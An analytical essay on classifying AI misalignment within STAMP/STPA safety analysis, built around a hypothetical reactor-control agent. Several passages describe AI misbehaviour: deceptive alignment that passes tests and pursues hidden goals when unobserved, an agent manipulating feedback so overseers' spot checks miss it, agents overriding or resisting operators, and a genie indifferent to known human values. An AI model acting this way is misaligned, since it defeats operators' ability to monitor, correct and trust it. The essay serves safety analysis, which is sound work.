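# Where AI misalignment fits among STAMP's causes of unsafe control

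## How STAMP explains unsafe control, and what misalignment means

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of why accidents happen. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced it in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, which proposed that engineers treat safety as a control problem. She was criticizing the models that most safety engineers used then and many still use, which describe an accident as a chain of events, usually one failure causing the next. Engineers who use those models try to prevent accidents by making parts stronger or adding spares, which helps much less when an accident happens without any part failing.

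One of her examples is an accident at a chemical plant in England in which every component, including the software, worked as specified. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a batch reactor and of cooling water into a condenser that took heat out of the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the software should leave every controlled variable as it was and sound an alarm. When the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, it sounded the alarm and froze the controls. By coincidence, catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only started to increase the flow of water. The water flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents escaped into the air.

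An explanation in STAMP starts from a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that the system has to enforce. In the English plant, water had to flow into the condenser whenever catalyst started to flow into the reactor, so the software had to open the water valve before the catalyst valve. The investigator then works out why nothing enforced the constraint, which Leveson prefers to asking whom to blame. Broken parts still count as causes in STAMP, but they are only one of several ways that control can be inadequate.

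Engineers use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) to apply STAMP before an accident happens. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the method into four steps. First, analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which system states, called hazards, would lead to those losses in worst-case surroundings. Second, they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Third, they look for control actions that could be unsafe. Fourth, they write loss scenarios, which explain how those unsafe actions could come about. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) applies the same steps to AI systems that escape human control, partly because STPA can reveal risks that are not obvious.

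### The control loop

The basic unit of a control structure is a feedback loop. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback from it, usually through sensors. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the controller contains a process model, which holds its beliefs about the process and its surroundings, and a control algorithm, which selects control actions. According to *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024), the algorithm determines which actions are appropriate "given current beliefs".

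"Belief" is a technical term here and does not imply a mind. A thermostat's process model may contain only the current temperature, the setpoint and a few rules about how temperature changes, while an air traffic controller needs a far larger one. For human controllers, engineers usually speak of a mental model and decision-making, but the control loop is the same. Leveson intends this, because she wants one model to cover both people and software. Following the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, she holds that any controller needs a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of the process and a way to find out what state the process is in.

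The loss of the Mars Polar Lander is a clear example of a failure in the control loop. The spacecraft's software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The legs also produced false touchdown signals when they unfolded, which the software requirements did not mention. This false feedback changed the process model to "on the ground" while the lander was still in the air, and the software cut the engines 40 metres up. The rule that engines stop at touchdown was correct, but the process model was wrong.

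Real systems have many control loops arranged in a hierarchy. On an airliner, the flight crew controls the automation, which controls the brakes and other physical systems, so the automation is both a controller and a controlled process. A higher position in the diagram represents authority, but Leveson and Thomas warn that authority does not guarantee obedience. An arrow from one box down to another means that a channel for commands exists, and the analysis examines whether the lower box follows them. They add that a lower controller may sometimes be right to disregard a command, if following it would cause a loss that nobody foresaw. The warning matters for AI systems because they usually sit below human operators in the hierarchy.

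### Unsafe control actions

An unsafe control action, in the definition of Leveson and Thomas, is one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Withholding an action can be as unsafe as issuing one. They sort the possibilities into four types, and their example is an automatic brake that slows an airliner after landing:

- The controller does not provide the action: the aircraft is rolling down the runway after landing and the automatic brake does nothing.
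- The controller provides an action that leads to a hazard: it brakes during a normal takeoff.
- The timing or the order is wrong: it brakes too long after touchdown.
- The action stops too soon or goes on too long: it releases the brakes before the aircraft is down to taxi speed. This type applies only to actions that have a duration.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. Braking too weakly, or on only one side, counts as the second type.

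They require analysts to describe an unsafe control action by naming the controller, the type, the action, the context and the hazard. The context must be the true state of the world. "The automatic brake provides the brake command during normal takeoff" is therefore correct, but "The automatic brake provides the brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing" is a mistake, because it includes a cause in the description of the action. Separating what the controller did from why it did it leaves room for several explanations of the same action.

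Some scenarios involve no unsafe control action. The controller issues the right command, but it has no effect because an actuator sticks or a wire is loose. These failures occur on the path between the controller and the process, and they have little to do with the controller's goals.

### Why a controller acts unsafely

After analysts identify an unsafe control action, they work backwards to find its possible causes. Leveson and Thomas give four general reasons why a controller might behave unsafely.

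The simplest cause is failure of the controller. Its hardware breaks or loses power, and the brake command never arrives. According to Leveson, software on its own does not fail in this sense. It does what its developers intended, and that turns out to be unsafe.

The second reason is an inadequate control algorithm, and Leveson and Thomas list three ways this can happen. Somebody may implement the specified algorithm badly. The specified algorithm may itself be flawed, as when a flight crew does not switch off a malfunctioning brake unit because the operating procedures never told them to do so on seeing the fault light. Or the algorithm may become inadequate over time, as things change or degrade. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives examples of this last kind. The Ariane 5 rocket kept the Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory, and it was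 lost shortly after launch. Engineers analysed the hazards of early pacemakers on the assumption that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office during programming, but doctors later began to implant them in children. Leveson and Thomas also describe a common flaw in which the algorithm assumes that its previous command worked. For example, a brake controller may not brake because it assumes the aircraft is already braking. Where security is at stake, they have analysts ask whether an adversary could have introduced the flaw.

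The controller may also receive an unsafe control input, meaning that another controller gave it a wrong instruction or left out something it needed. Leveson's example is the 1994 shootdown of American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq by American F-15 fighters. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types that could not receive their jam-resistant radio broadcasts, and were instructed to switch to an ordinary radio mode for any aircraft on it. Black Hawks could not receive the broadcasts but were missing from the list, so the pilots used the jam-resistant mode and the helicopters could not hear them. In STPA, analysts attribute such a flaw to the controller that issued the instruction and look for it among that controller's unsafe control actions.

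That leaves the inadequate process model, to which Leveson attributes most accidents that arise from interactions between working components. A process model is flawed when it does not match reality, and Leveson and Thomas list four routes to a mismatch:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback or information.
- It receives correct feedback but misinterprets or ignores it.
- It does not receive the feedback when it needs it, or ever.
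- The necessary feedback does not exist in the design.

In the braking example, the measured wheel speed may drop to zero for a moment during anti-skid operation, and the brake controller concludes that the aircraft has stopped. On a wet runway the wheels may slide without spinning up, so the controller gets no touchdown signal and still treats the aircraft as airborne. "Ignores" covers a controller that is switched off or busy with another task, and also one whose process model has no place for the information. Leveson and Thomas count among a controller's beliefs not only the present state of the process but also what the process can do, what it will do next and what other controllers are doing.

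Leveson and Thomas claim that their four types of unsafe control action are complete, but they don't claim the same of these reasons. In an appendix on finding causes, they say that their guidance is almost surely incomplete, particularly for unusual systems, and that analysts should not use it as a checklist. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, has since proposed a more formal way to construct scenarios, partly to help reviewers find gaps. The method therefore leaves room for other reasons. Still, the list has served for a wide range of human and automated controllers, and it would be odd to add to it without first checking whether the existing entries are enough.

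### Misalignment

Misalignment is a difference between an AI system's objectives and those its designers or operators intended. An objective here is whatever a controller actually pursues, while a responsibility is what the control structure assigns to it. For example, an airline pilot is responsible for landing safely and may also have the objective of getting home for dinner, which usually doesn't conflict with that responsibility.

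This gap rarely arises in hand-written software, because the program has no aims apart from those in its code, though the code may be wrong, as at the English plant. For many AI systems, engineers instead define a score, often called a reward, and run a training process that adjusts the system until it scores well. The result is a learned policy, a mapping from inputs to actions that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers disagree about whether such a policy contains anything that deserves to be called an objective. If it does, the objective can go wrong in two places, and alignment researchers have names for both.

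Suppose engineers train an agent to run a chemical reactor. They want as much product as possible without the pressure ever passing a safe limit. If they reward the agent for each tonne of product and forget to include the limit, the reward is wrong even if the agent learns it exactly. This is outer misalignment, in which the objective the designers specified differs from the one they intended.

Now suppose they get the score right, with a heavy penalty for every breach of the limit. In their simulator, however, high pressure always triggers an automatic shutdown, which greatly reduces output. An agent that pursues only output will therefore vent in time, and so will an agent that respects the limit for its own sake. Both earn the same score, so training can't distinguish between them. In a plant without the automatic shutdown, they behave differently. If training happened to produce the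 agent that pursues only output, this is inner misalignment, because the specified objective was right but the system learned a different one.

A rough way to separate the two is to score the bad behaviour on the designers' own measure. The agent from the first story gets full marks despite breaching the limit, while the agent from the second would lose marks if the measure were still being applied. Real cases can mix the two, and they may look the same from outside.

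Misalignment is a property of the controller, whereas an unsafe control action is something the controller does or fails to do in a given context. A misaligned agent may run a plant safely for years if its goals happen to require safe operation, and even a perfectly aligned agent may cause an explosion because a gauge is broken.

### The vent that stays shut

The plant is now in service. The agent reads the reactor pressure from a sensor and can open or close a vent. Opening the vent lowers the pressure but wastes product. Human operators above the agent set production targets and can give it instructions. The safety constraint is that the reactor pressure must never exceed a particular value, an example that *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) gives for the process industries. The hazard is pressure above that value, and the losses are a toxic release or an explosion,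 and injuries to people.

One night the pressure passes the limit and the agent leaves the vent closed. An analyst would write the unsafe control action like this: the agent does not provide the open-vent command when reactor pressure is above the safe limit. It belongs to the first of the four types, an action not provided. At least four explanations fit:

- The agent believes the pressure is safe, because a blocked sensor line keeps returning an old reading.
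- Its rule for opening the vent has the wrong threshold, somewhere above the safe limit.
- Its operators told it to put output first, and it followed the instruction.
- It knows that the pressure is dangerous and keeps the vent shut because it cares more about output.

For "cares" in the last explanation to apply, output only has to outweigh the limit when the agent selects an action; the agent need not feel anything. Either of the two training mistakes could have made the agent this way.

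Of the four reasons, the blocked sensor line clearly belongs under inadequate process models, because it gives the controller incorrect feedback. The repair is to fix the sensor or add a second one. The wrong threshold is an inadequate control algorithm, whether someone specified the wrong number or mistyped the right one, and the repair is to change the number. The operators' instruction is an unsafe control input, so the analyst looks one level up in the control structure and asks why they gave it.

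The agent that knows the danger and does not vent is harder to classify. Its hardware works, its pressure reading and its forecast are correct, and no operator told it to accept the danger. This rules out failure, bad input and (apparently) false belief, leaving only the control algorithm. There is a case for classifying it there, since the control algorithm is by definition whatever selects the actions. But the three algorithm flaws that Leveson and Thomas list concern a specified procedure that is badly implemented, badly designed or out of date, and it is not obvious that an agent pursuing something its designers never wanted fits any of these. One could also argue that the agent must have a false belief, perhaps about what its designers want, or that the list has a gap and needs a separate entry for a controller with the wrong objective.

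## Misalignment as a flawed process model

Leveson traces most accidents in which no component fails to false process models, so a false process model is the natural first explanation to consider for why the agent keeps the vent shut. But two controllers in the plant could have one. The operators, who control the agent, may be wrong about what it pursues, and the agent, which controls the vent, may be wrong about the reactor or about what the operators want. The claim that misalignment is a process-model flaw could refer to either controller, and accepting it for one gives an analyst no reason to accept it for the other.

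### What the overseers believe about the AI

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) looks at the problem from the overseers' side. It provides a table of prompts for safety engineers to work through when a system contains AI, filled in for one simple arrangement in which a human controls a process that has an AI inside it, during normal operation. It leaves out arrangements in which the AI is itself the controller or assists a human one, as well as interactions between separate AI systems.

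In this arrangement, the process model is a person's beliefs about the AI. Barrett and colleagues list what the person can get wrong, including the AI's goals, capabilities, past behaviour and awareness of its own situation. They describe six loss scenarios, three of which concern objectives. In outer and inner misalignment, the controller believes that the AI pursues the intended objective because testing did not reveal that it pursues a different one. In deceptive alignment, the controller believes that testing has verified the AI's objectives, but the AI recognised the tests, behaved well during them and follows its real objective when detection is unlikely. In the other three scenarios, the controller is also mistaken, and either underestimates the AI's capabilities, overestimates them or fails to notice that conditions have drifted from those in training.

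The misaligned AI turns up again under a different heading, the controlled process. Here Barrett and colleagues describe four ways in which an AI might not carry out a control action:

- It understands the system's purpose better than the controller does, and refuses because obeying would create a hazard.
- It optimises only some of the intended goals.
- It has all the intended goals but ranks them differently.
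- It has other goals altogether, and complies only when compliance doesn't get in their way.

Their summary tables list the cause of the last of these as "controller process model failure", where the control action is leaving the AI running or using the kill switch. Outer misalignment appears in a separate column, for the characteristics of AI that underlie the cause. So the flaw in the process model is that the human did not know about the AI's divergent goal, and the goal itself is background.

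In their worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read terrorism suspects' chats and flag any bomb plot. During development the agent learned to value privacy highly, and it now leaves some plots unflagged because a flag would identify the people involved. Barrett and colleagues attribute the missed plots to "inadequate operation" by the AI and a "flawed process model" held by the human controller, who does not know what the privacy goal implies.

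They give the same two causes for a more unusual case, in which the agent acquires its own goal of learning as much as it can from the internet and from other agents. While pursuing it, the agent absorbs misinformation, concludes that one group means no harm whatever its members write, and manipulates the feedback so that the controller's spot checks miss the unflagged chats. The framework has no place to record the agent's false belief about the group, because the agent is not the controller.

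STPA looks for the causes of a particular unsafe control action by a particular controller. At the reactor, one such action is that the operators do not take the agent out of service when it ranks output above the pressure limit. If they did not know how it ranked them, a flawed process model is the right diagnosis, and better testing and monitoring of the agent is the right repair. Barrett and colleagues seem correct about that action. But the agent's failure to open the vent is a different unsafe control action by a different controller, and the operators' ignorance explains only why the agent was still in service, not why it failed to open the vent.

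If the operators' knowledge changes, the human cause can move to a different heading while the agent stays the same. Suppose they discover the agent's ranking but keep running it because the plant has come to depend on it. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of case, in which people see that they should restrict an AI but are unwilling to because they depend on it, under inadequate control algorithms.

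A flawed process model can also occur without misalignment, because an overseer can be wrong about an AI that has the right goals. In another of the chat-monitoring cases, the human controller orders the agent to flag every use of a certain term. The agent works out that this would overwhelm the human staff with false alarms, and does not comply. The controller doesn't understand why and forces the change through, which increases the danger. The flawed process model is the controller's, and the agent is serving the system's purpose better than its instructions do.

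A related version of the claim attributes the flawed process model to the developers. Leveson gives developers process models too, and one of her examples is a programmer whose model of the required behaviour differs from the engineers'. By that standard, both of the training mistakes that could have produced the reactor agent began with a false belief among its developers, about the reward in one case and about the simulator in the other. Most misaligned systems probably begin in a similar way, since few people would build one knowingly. An analyst who wants to stop the next team from making the same mistake should record the false belief, because it explains how the agent got its objective. That explanation still leaves the agent's own behaviour on the night unclassified.

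Barrett and colleagues state that their framework does not attempt to address alignment. They note that an AI can be both a controller and a controlled process at once, and they describe an AI controller's process model as the understanding of the controlled process that it acquired in training. They then set that case aside to focus on humans.

### What the AI believes about its process

With the agent as the controller, there is a short argument that misalignment is not a flaw in its process model:

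1. A process model is flawed when it does not match reality.
2. An objective does not describe reality, so it can neither match reality nor fail to match it.
3. Therefore an objective that differs from the intended one is not a flaw in the process model.

The first premise is close to the wording of Leveson and Thomas. Leveson's definition is slightly wider, since it also requires a correct model to be consistent with the models that other controllers use. Misalignment can still occur when this requirement is met, because it concerns only models of the process. The agent and its operators can agree on the pressure, the forecast and the strength of the vessel, and still disagree about what to do.

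The argument depends more on the second premise. Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, gave the classic illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down whatever he puts in his basket. The two lists may contain the same words, but Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains that the difference appears when a list and the basket disagree, because the detective corrects his list and the shopper changes what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are supposed to follow the world, as the detective's list follows the basket, while the world is supposed to follow desires and intentions, as the basket follows the shopper's list.

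The reactor agent has both kinds. When the gauge disagrees with the agent's stored pressure value, the agent updates that value. When production falls short of the agent's target, the agent keeps the target and changes the plant.

The second premise may be false of STAMP, however. In Leveson's thermostat example, the process model contains both the setpoint and the current temperature. She also says that every process model must contain the required relationship among the system's variables, their current values, and the ways they can change. A required relationship is a prescription, and if prescriptions are part of the process model, an analyst could say that a bad objective is a bad entry in it.

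This is a fair point about where things are stored, but the two numbers in the thermostat still have opposite directions of fit. If the sensor reads 17 degrees, the thermostat corrects a stored temperature of 19 to 17, but it responds to a setpoint of 21 by turning on the heating. If somebody sets the setpoint to 30 by accident, no measurement of the room will expose the mistake, however good the sensor. The causes Leveson and Thomas give for flawed process models are all problems with feedback or other information. None of them covers a thermostat that has an accurate temperature reading and the wrong setpoint.

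They fit only if we treat the setpoint as a record of what the occupant wants. The setpoint then describes something, so it can be false.

### Could wanting be a kind of believing?

A more radical objection starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that certain desires are beliefs, or at least always come with them. If wanting something amounts to believing that it would be good, the agent's attachment to output is a belief about goodness. That belief could be false, in which case the second premise of the argument above would fail.

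The philosopher David Lewis attacked this idea, the desire-as-belief thesis, in a 1988 paper reprinted as Lewis (2009), *Desire as belief*. In the version of the thesis that Bradley and Stefánsson discuss in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, a rational person desires something exactly to the degree that she believes or expects it to be good. Lewis defended what he called a Humean thesis about motivation, after David Hume, which holds that desire alone moves people and their beliefs only tell them how to serve their desires.

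The case against the thesis comes from decision theory, where the desirability of a proposition A is the average desirability of the ways A might come true, weighted by how probable each is given A. Learning A does not change those weights, so it does not change how desirable A is. Let G be the proposition that A is good. If the desirability of A always equals the probability of G, then learning A cannot change the probability of G either. A and G must therefore be statistically independent, and remain so whatever else the person learns.

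They can't remain so. Suppose A and G are independent and each has a probability of one half, so the four combinations (both true, only A, only G, neither) have a probability of one quarter each. The person then learns that at least one of the two is true, which leaves three combinations at one third each. The probability of G is now two thirds, but the probability of G given A is still one half, so the thesis fails for this person.

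*David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997) strengthens Lewis's result but also gives the anti-Humean three possible replies. She can adopt a form of causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it brings about instead of by what it is evidence for. She can also reply that the proof applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents, or that decision theory cannot express her view. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, question the proof's assumption that "A is good" stays the same proposition as the agent learns things. It need not if what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof is unsound because one of its assumptions is provably false by Lewis's own principles, although he concedes that most critics accept the proof and dispute only its importance.

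In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) offers a weaker thesis that he thinks both sides should accept. A rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness, which is consistent with decision theory and does not reduce desiring to believing. *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance* defends a similar thesis, and its argument also supports a generalised form of desire-as-belief in which goodness comes in several levels.

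Lewis's proof is still disputed, so it would be unwise to classify the reactor agent on the strength of it, but the classification doesn't depend on the proof. Suppose that the anti-Humean is right and that the agent keeps the vent shut because it falsely believes a full batch to be better than a safe reactor. An analyst could record that as a false belief, but she would find no missing or incorrect feedback to explain it, because no instrument at the plant measures whether output is better than safety. The belief would in effect be an objective, and the analyst would still have to find some way to change it other than informing the agent about its process. The argument depends only on the claim that an agent can be right about the plant and its operators and still not do what the operators want, and nothing in the replies to Lewis rules that out.

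### What the operators want, as something to find out

The best counter-argument starts from the setpoint as a record of somebody's wishes. An agent can be wrong about what its operators want, just as it can be wrong about any other fact about its surroundings. Leveson and Thomas describe a simple case. Their brake controller is responsible for braking when the flight crew asks, so its process model tracks whether the crew is requesting braking, using feedback from the brake pedal. If the pedal's sensor sticks, the controller wrongly believes that nobody wants the brakes.

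In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues extended the idea from single requests to lasting preferences, in a model now called an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability distribution over θ and revises it as it watches what the human does. It aims to satisfy the human's preferences, whatever they turn out to be.

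Suppose the reactor agent is built on this plan and considers two possibilities: the operators would accept a brief excess of pressure for the sake of the batch, or they want the limit kept no matter what. With invented numbers, keeping the vent shut is worth 10 in the first case and −100 in the second, and opening it is worth 0 in both. If p is the agent's probability that the operators would accept the excess, keeping the vent shut has an expected value of 10p − 100(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. An agent that has watched its operators chase production targets for months might have p at 0.95. It keeps the vent shut, with an expected value of 4.5, and this is a mistake because the operators want the limit kept.

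This agent is misaligned by the definition, at least in what it pursues at the plant, because it pursues something its designers did not intend. The flaw is a false belief, and the ordinary STPA remedy of giving the agent a way to ask the operators works. If asking has no downside and the operators answer honestly, the agent can keep the vent shut when they approve and open it when they don't. On its own estimate, that is worth 0.95 × 10, or 9.5, compared with 4.5 without asking, so it asks. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues made a similar point about shutdown in 2017. They showed that a robot that is unsure of a person's preferences has a reason to leave its off switch in that person's hands, provided that the person judges well enough.

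So some misalignment is a flawed process model. How much depends on how many AI systems are like this one, and the condition is demanding. If p were exactly 1, the agent would gain nothing by asking (10 against 10), and no answer could change its belief, because a reasoner who gives the truth a probability of zero never comes to believe it. That would still be a process-model flaw, one in which the model has no place for the information, but feedback at the plant would no longer repair it.

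More importantly, evidence about θ changes what the agent does only because the agent is already trying to do what θ requires. Its designers gave it that aim, and the agent does not estimate or revise it. An assistance game therefore describes an agent that has the right ultimate objective but may be mistaken about what that objective involves. It doesn't show that having the wrong ultimate objective is the same sort of mistake.

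### The agent that knows and is not moved

Setting p to 0 isolates the wrong objective by making the agent certain, and correct, that the operators want the limit kept. The assistance agent then values keeping the vent shut at −100, so it opens the vent. A second agent values the batch at 10 whatever the operators want. It has the same pressure reading, forecast and certainty about the operators, but it keeps the vent shut. Because the two agents have identical beliefs, their beliefs cannot explain why they act differently.

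Writers on AI safety often use a genie to show that an AI could understand human values without acting on them. Somebody asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil his values and gets a catastrophe. This could happen even if the genie was able to help, wished him no harm and understood him perfectly, better than he understood himself, because that knowledge might play no part in how it chose what to do. The genie would treat the knowledge as one more fact about the world, like the boiling point of water, useful when it bore on the genie's own ends.

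If an analyst using STPA records the agent's behaviour as a flawed process model, she will recommend better sensors or a clearer statement of what the operators want, but the vent will stay shut. More accurate information might even make matters worse, because an agent that predicts its operators well can more easily keep them from interfering. Finding out whether a given AI system resembles this agent or the mistaken one requires experiments on what models believed when they misbehaved.

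A common reply is that if an agent understands what its operators mean, its designers need only tell it to do what they mean. This doesn't work for a system with a hand-written goal that becomes more capable later. Its programmers have to fix the objective when the system understands very little, and by the time it understands what they meant, it is already pursuing something else and has no reason to switch. Large language models don't follow this pattern closely. Their initial training on text teaches them a great deal about what people want before developers train them to be assistants. The concept of "what the operators mean" already exists inside the system at that point, and developers can try to train it to act on that concept.

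This may well reduce the chance of an agent that knows but does not care. It doesn't rule one out, because the later training rewards behaviour, and more than one objective can produce the rewarded behaviour, as with the agent in the simulator.

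## Misalignment as an inadequate control algorithm

If the reactor agent knows the pressure, the danger and what its operators want, the fault must lie in the steps between those beliefs and the closed vent. In STAMP, those steps belong to the control algorithm. Leveson and Thomas allow this algorithm to use previous inputs and outputs and "other factors" as well as the process model, which seems broad enough to cover a learned policy and whatever objective it pursues.

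### Whatever turns beliefs into actions

The case for classifying misalignment as an inadequate control algorithm starts from the two agents that had the same beliefs but acted differently, because one valued what its operators wanted and the other valued the batch. Suppose they also have the same instructions and history. If a controller's actions depend only on its beliefs, inputs and algorithm, then the two agents must have different algorithms.

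Decision theory helps to show where. An agent that maximises expected value picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

EV(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *s* runs over the states the plant might be in, P(s) is the probability the agent assigns to each state, and U(a, s) is how much the agent values the result of doing *a* in that state. P belongs to the process model, and the rule "pick the largest sum" belongs to the algorithm. The two agents have the same P and the same rule, and differ only in U. Since U describes nothing about the plant and matters only when the agent chooses, it seems to belong with the algorithm.

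The wording lets a critic read U as one of the "other factors", which are inputs to the algorithm and not part of it. The agent's algorithm would then be faultless but work from a bad U. However, the four reasons Leveson and Thomas give for unsafe behaviour don't include a bad "other factor", so unless another controller supplied U, an analyst can only put the problem under the algorithm.

People who have applied STPA to AI have not settled the matter either. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts the method for machine learning and tries it on three systems. It describes an agent trained by rewards as a controller whose process model is its map of the environment and whose control algorithm is its reward model. Yet its guideline for practitioners lists the controller's objective as part of the process model.

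### The parts of a thermostat

A thermostat is a simple example of what depends on this choice. A slide from Hanover College's *PSY/CS330 Human Factors* (2001) divides one into its parts. The reference input, or setpoint, is 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and a wall thermometer reads 73. A comparator finds the difference, and the furnace turns off.

A thermostat's reading, switching rule, and setpoint can each go wrong separately. If a lamp under the thermometer causes a false reading, the furnace stays off in a cold room. If the switch is wired backwards, the switching rule is wrong and the furnace runs whenever the room is too warm. If the setpoint is 90, the house becomes unbearably hot even though the thermometer and the switch work perfectly.

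Whether a setpoint of 90 makes the algorithm wrong depends on how one writes the rule. If the rule is "heat when the reading is below the setpoint", it is the same rule at 72 and at 90, so the setpoint is an input and the algorithm is fine. If the rule is "heat when the reading is below 90", the number is part of the algorithm, so the algorithm is wrong. Both rules describe the same furnace behavior, and no experiment on the house could show which is correct.

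In STPA, though, the classification depends on where the number came from. If an occupant turned the dial to 90, it is an unsafe control input from another controller, whereas if the manufacturer fixed the number at 90, the specified algorithm is flawed. A wrong number can also count as a flawed process model. A Titan/Centaur rocket and the Milstar satellite it carried were lost because of a typing error in a load tape, which held data that the software used to compute its steering commands. Leveson treats that data as part of the process model. Leveson and Thomas do the same with the tuning constants of a PID controller, a common industrial device that computes its correction from the present error, the accumulated past error and the rate at which the error is changing. They regard the constants, which weight these three terms, as beliefs about how the process responds.

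That treatment is reasonable for a tuning constant, because an engineer can measure the process and show that the constant is wrong. Measuring the process can't show that a setpoint or the reactor agent's preference for output is wrong. Training fixed that preference together with the rest of the policy, so the agent is most like the thermostat that left the factory set to 90. An agent that takes its goal from an operator's instruction is more like the thermostat with a dial.

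### Specification, implementation and change

Misalignment has a plausible counterpart to each of the three algorithm flaws that Leveson and Thomas list, though none fits perfectly.

The agent whose reward left out the pressure limit looks like a case of flawed specification. Rismani and colleagues analyse a medical example, an insulin pump run by a reward-trained agent. They list seven loss scenarios for the pump, with improper design of the reward function listed separately from improper design and training of the algorithm. One danger they identify is a reward that favours quick drops in blood glucose over the patient's long-term health. The pump was still at the research stage and the analysis was done on paper, so it shows that analysts can account for a bad reward using STPA, but not how often bad rewards cause harm.

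A flight crew's specified algorithm sets out what to do, such as switching off the brake unit when the fault light comes on. A reward function, however, specifies how the training process scores what the agent did. Many different policies may score well, and the designers don't choose among them. Some agents consult a model of the reward while they operate, so for them the reward model is part of the control algorithm. Many others use the reward only during training, and their trained policies select actions without computing any score.

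Rismani and colleagues also analyze the design stage, with the developer as the controller. Specifying the reward is one of the developer's control actions, and it can be unsafe like any other. The designers' mistake seems to belong there. Like the developers' false beliefs about the simulator, it explains how the agent got its objective but leaves open how to describe the agent's own algorithm.

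When an agent learns the wrong goal despite a correct reward, the obvious counterpart in STAMP is flawed implementation. Training, like programming, turns a statement of what the designers want into something that runs, and it can introduce errors. For a hospital system that warns of sepsis in premature infants, Rismani and colleagues would likewise classify a deficiency in the model's training as an inadequate control algorithm.

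It is hard to show that the implementation departs from the specification. With hand-written software, a reviewer can compare the two, see that the specification requires the vent to open at 10 bar but the code has 12, and point to the line. A learned policy has no such line and no written procedure to compare it with. The reviewer can only compare its behaviour with the reward, and the agent that pursues output passed that test in the simulator.

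The label is also too broad. Almost no learned policy does exactly what its designers want, so nearly all are flawed implementations to some degree. A policy that respects the limit but vents a few seconds late because its training was too short would get the same label as one that doesn't value the limit at all.

Change over time has the clearest counterpart in misalignment. Rismani and colleagues argue that AI adds a class of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually consider, in which retraining, updates or wider use change what a system does faster than its safeguards change. Leveson and Thomas describe a related hazard in aircraft, where a manufacturer may update software over the internet without involving the pilot or the airline's maintenance staff. If a supplier retrained the reactor agent on data from a plant that rewarded output more heavily, the agent might stop venting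 when it used to, and an analyst could fairly say that its control algorithm had become inadequate.

The agent from the simulator fits here as well as under flawed implementation, which makes it awkward to classify. Like the Ariane software, it was safe until its environment changed, and nothing inside it degraded. The analyst's standard determines whether its algorithm became inadequate or always was.

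None of this rules out the classification, because STAMP already covers controllers whose algorithms nobody fully specified. Leveson says that human control algorithms depend on initial training, on the procedures operators receive, and on feedback and experimentation over time. Apart from the procedures, this describes fairly well how a learned policy develops. Analysts can call an operator's decision-making inadequate without a written version of it, so they should be able to do the same for a policy.

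### Two objections to the heading

One objection is that a category that covers everything between belief and action explains very little. The argument for putting misalignment there worked by elimination, so it would succeed however misaligned agents turned out to work. An engineer learns little from a claim that no finding could overturn.

Leveson and Thomas give a version of this warning about the other main heading, "flawed process model". They say analysts should not stop there, because the heading doesn't tell anyone what safeguard to build, and should go on to ask why the model is flawed. The same advice applies to "inadequate control algorithm", which already covers quite different problems. Their examples include a brake computer whose processing delays make its command late and a crew whose procedures left out a step, and these need different safeguards. The objection is right that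 the heading is not an explanation, but it wasn't one for these cases either. Analysts can still use it for misalignment if they also record that the cause was the agent's objective.

A second objection is that misalignment behaves differently from other algorithm flaws. A faulty rule usually causes a local error, while a divergent objective can cause many different unsafe actions in many contexts, as the reactor agent example shows.

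Suppose, with invented numbers, that the safe limit is 10 bar and the agent can raise an alarm, schedule maintenance and shut the reactor down, as well as control the vent. Each precaution reduces output but makes a breach of the limit less likely. Let λ be the number of tonnes of product the agent would give up to prevent one certain breach. If the agent considers each precaution on its own, it takes the precaution when λ times the reduction in the probability of a breach is greater than the tonnes of product lost. The designers intended λ to be 1,000, but training produced an agent with a λ of 2.

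| Precaution | Cost in tonnes | Reduction in chance of a breach | Worth at λ = 1,000 | Worth at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the vent | 5 | 0.90 | 900 | 1.8 |
| Raise an alarm, after which operators slow the feed | 3 | 0.50 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Stop for a day to inspect the relief valve | 40 | 0.10 | 100 | 0.2 |
| Shut the reactor down | 200 | 0.95 | 950 | 1.9 |

With λ at 1,000, every precaution is worth taking, and the agent takes all four. With λ at 2, it takes none of them. An agent with the intended λ but a faulty rule that opens the vent at 12 bar instead of 10 still raises the alarm, has the relief valve inspected and shuts down when it should. Its only unsafe action is to leave the vent closed between 10 and 12 bar.

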